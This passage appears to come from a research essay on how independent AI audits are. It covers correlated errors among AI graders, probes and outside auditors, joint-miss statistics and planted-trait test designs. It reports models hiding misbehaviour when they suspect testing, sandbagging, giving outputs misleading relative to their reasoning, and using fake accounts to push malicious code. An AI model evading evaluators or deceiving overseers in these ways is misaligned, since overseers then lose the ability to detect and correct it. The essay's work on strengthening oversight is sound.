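Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested independence directly, but on factual claims rather than motivations. They had pairs drawn from 15 models judge the same claims. Both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims when judged by their answers, and 9.1% when judged by probes. The probes did better because they were more accurate. Their errors were about as correlated (0.28) as those of the answers (0.25).

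Activations still look like the best candidate for a second channel, mainly because they could reveal reasoning that a model doesn't write down. But they don't solve evaluation awareness. They may show that a model suspects it is being tested, but if that suspicion keeps it from considering any bad action, the activations may contain no trace of what it would do otherwise.

### Graders with the same blind spots

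Language models read much of this evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes when they share a developer or a base architecture. That paper and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more accurate models also make more similar mistakes.

Choosing a grader from another model family may help only a little. With one kind of probe, Gorbett and colleagues found that it lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. One possible reason for these results is that a different grader may make more mistakes of its own.

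Adding more graders has limited value as well. If n graders are equally accurate and the correlation between any two is ρ, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven families were worth only about two independent votes. By this formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

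### Who controls the evidence?

An outside auditor with an unrelated grader still needs evidence, and the developer usually holds the model, the training records and the logs. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading audits from 0 to 3 separately on who controls the auditor, what technology the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest grade applies to the whole audit, so one that relies on logs under the developer's control gets at most a 1, however independent the auditor is.

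In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own alignment tests on the other's models. Rivals have little reason to overlook each other's faults, but they may share assumptions about what to look for.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had much deeper access to Anthropic in 2026. It measured how much AI was speeding up the company's research, not what motivated the models, but the arrangement shows what outside assessment can currently achieve. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free for the work.

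Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the removals and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't repeat the analysis as outsiders can with LIGO's strain data.

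The access did let METR disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

Government bodies such as the AI Security Institute (AISI) provide another outside check. AISI tests leading models before and after release, according to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. In one set of tests, it found that Claude Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than Opus 4.6 to produce outputs that were misleading when compared with its written reasoning. AISI might have missed this problem if it had looked only at the outputs.

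AISI and Anthropic also published separate investigations of the July incident. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The improvement might come from better training or from better recognition of tests. Having a second team helped expose this uncertainty but could not resolve it.

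Auditors could be made more financially independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that, at its highest level of assurance, someone other than the audited company should pay for the audit. It warns that even at this level, auditors could miss a completely new way of evading them.

### Counting joint misses

Researchers could measure how independent two instruments are by running both on the same planted cases and counting how often they miss together. If the instruments miss with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

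P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose each instrument misses 20 of 100 planted traits. If the instruments are independent, they should miss about four of the same traits. If they miss 12 of the same traits, the correlation between their misses is (0.12 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.5, and the second instrument catches only eight of the 20 traits the first one missed. A hundred traits would be enough to reveal a correlation this strong but not a weak one, because chance could easily raise the number of shared misses from the expected four to six.

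Some excess joint misses would appear even if the instruments had nothing in common. Suppose half the traits are easy, with each instrument missing 10% of them, and half are hard, with each missing 50%. Each instrument then misses 30% of traits overall, and both miss the same trait in (0.1² + 0.5²)/2, or 13%, of cases, compared with the 9% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a similar result in software engineering, where 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than independence would predict. Knowing the cause of the excess would help in designing better instruments, but anyone relying on the available ones needs to know the joint miss rate, whatever its cause.

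AuditBench offers a starting point, because Sheshadri and colleagues tried many tools on the same 56 models. However, one AI auditor used all the tools, so its blind spots would make the tools miss the same models more often. A better test would give each instrument to a different team and keep the answers sealed. Taylor and colleagues warn that several techniques looked promising only after their auditing game had ended, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. The test should also include models with no planted behavior, to measure how often the instruments raise the same false alarm.

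Some of the models with planted traits should hide them whenever they suspect they are being tested. Otherwise, the count would leave out evaluation awareness, which is probably the most important reason a model's behaviour and written reasoning would both mislead researchers at the same time.
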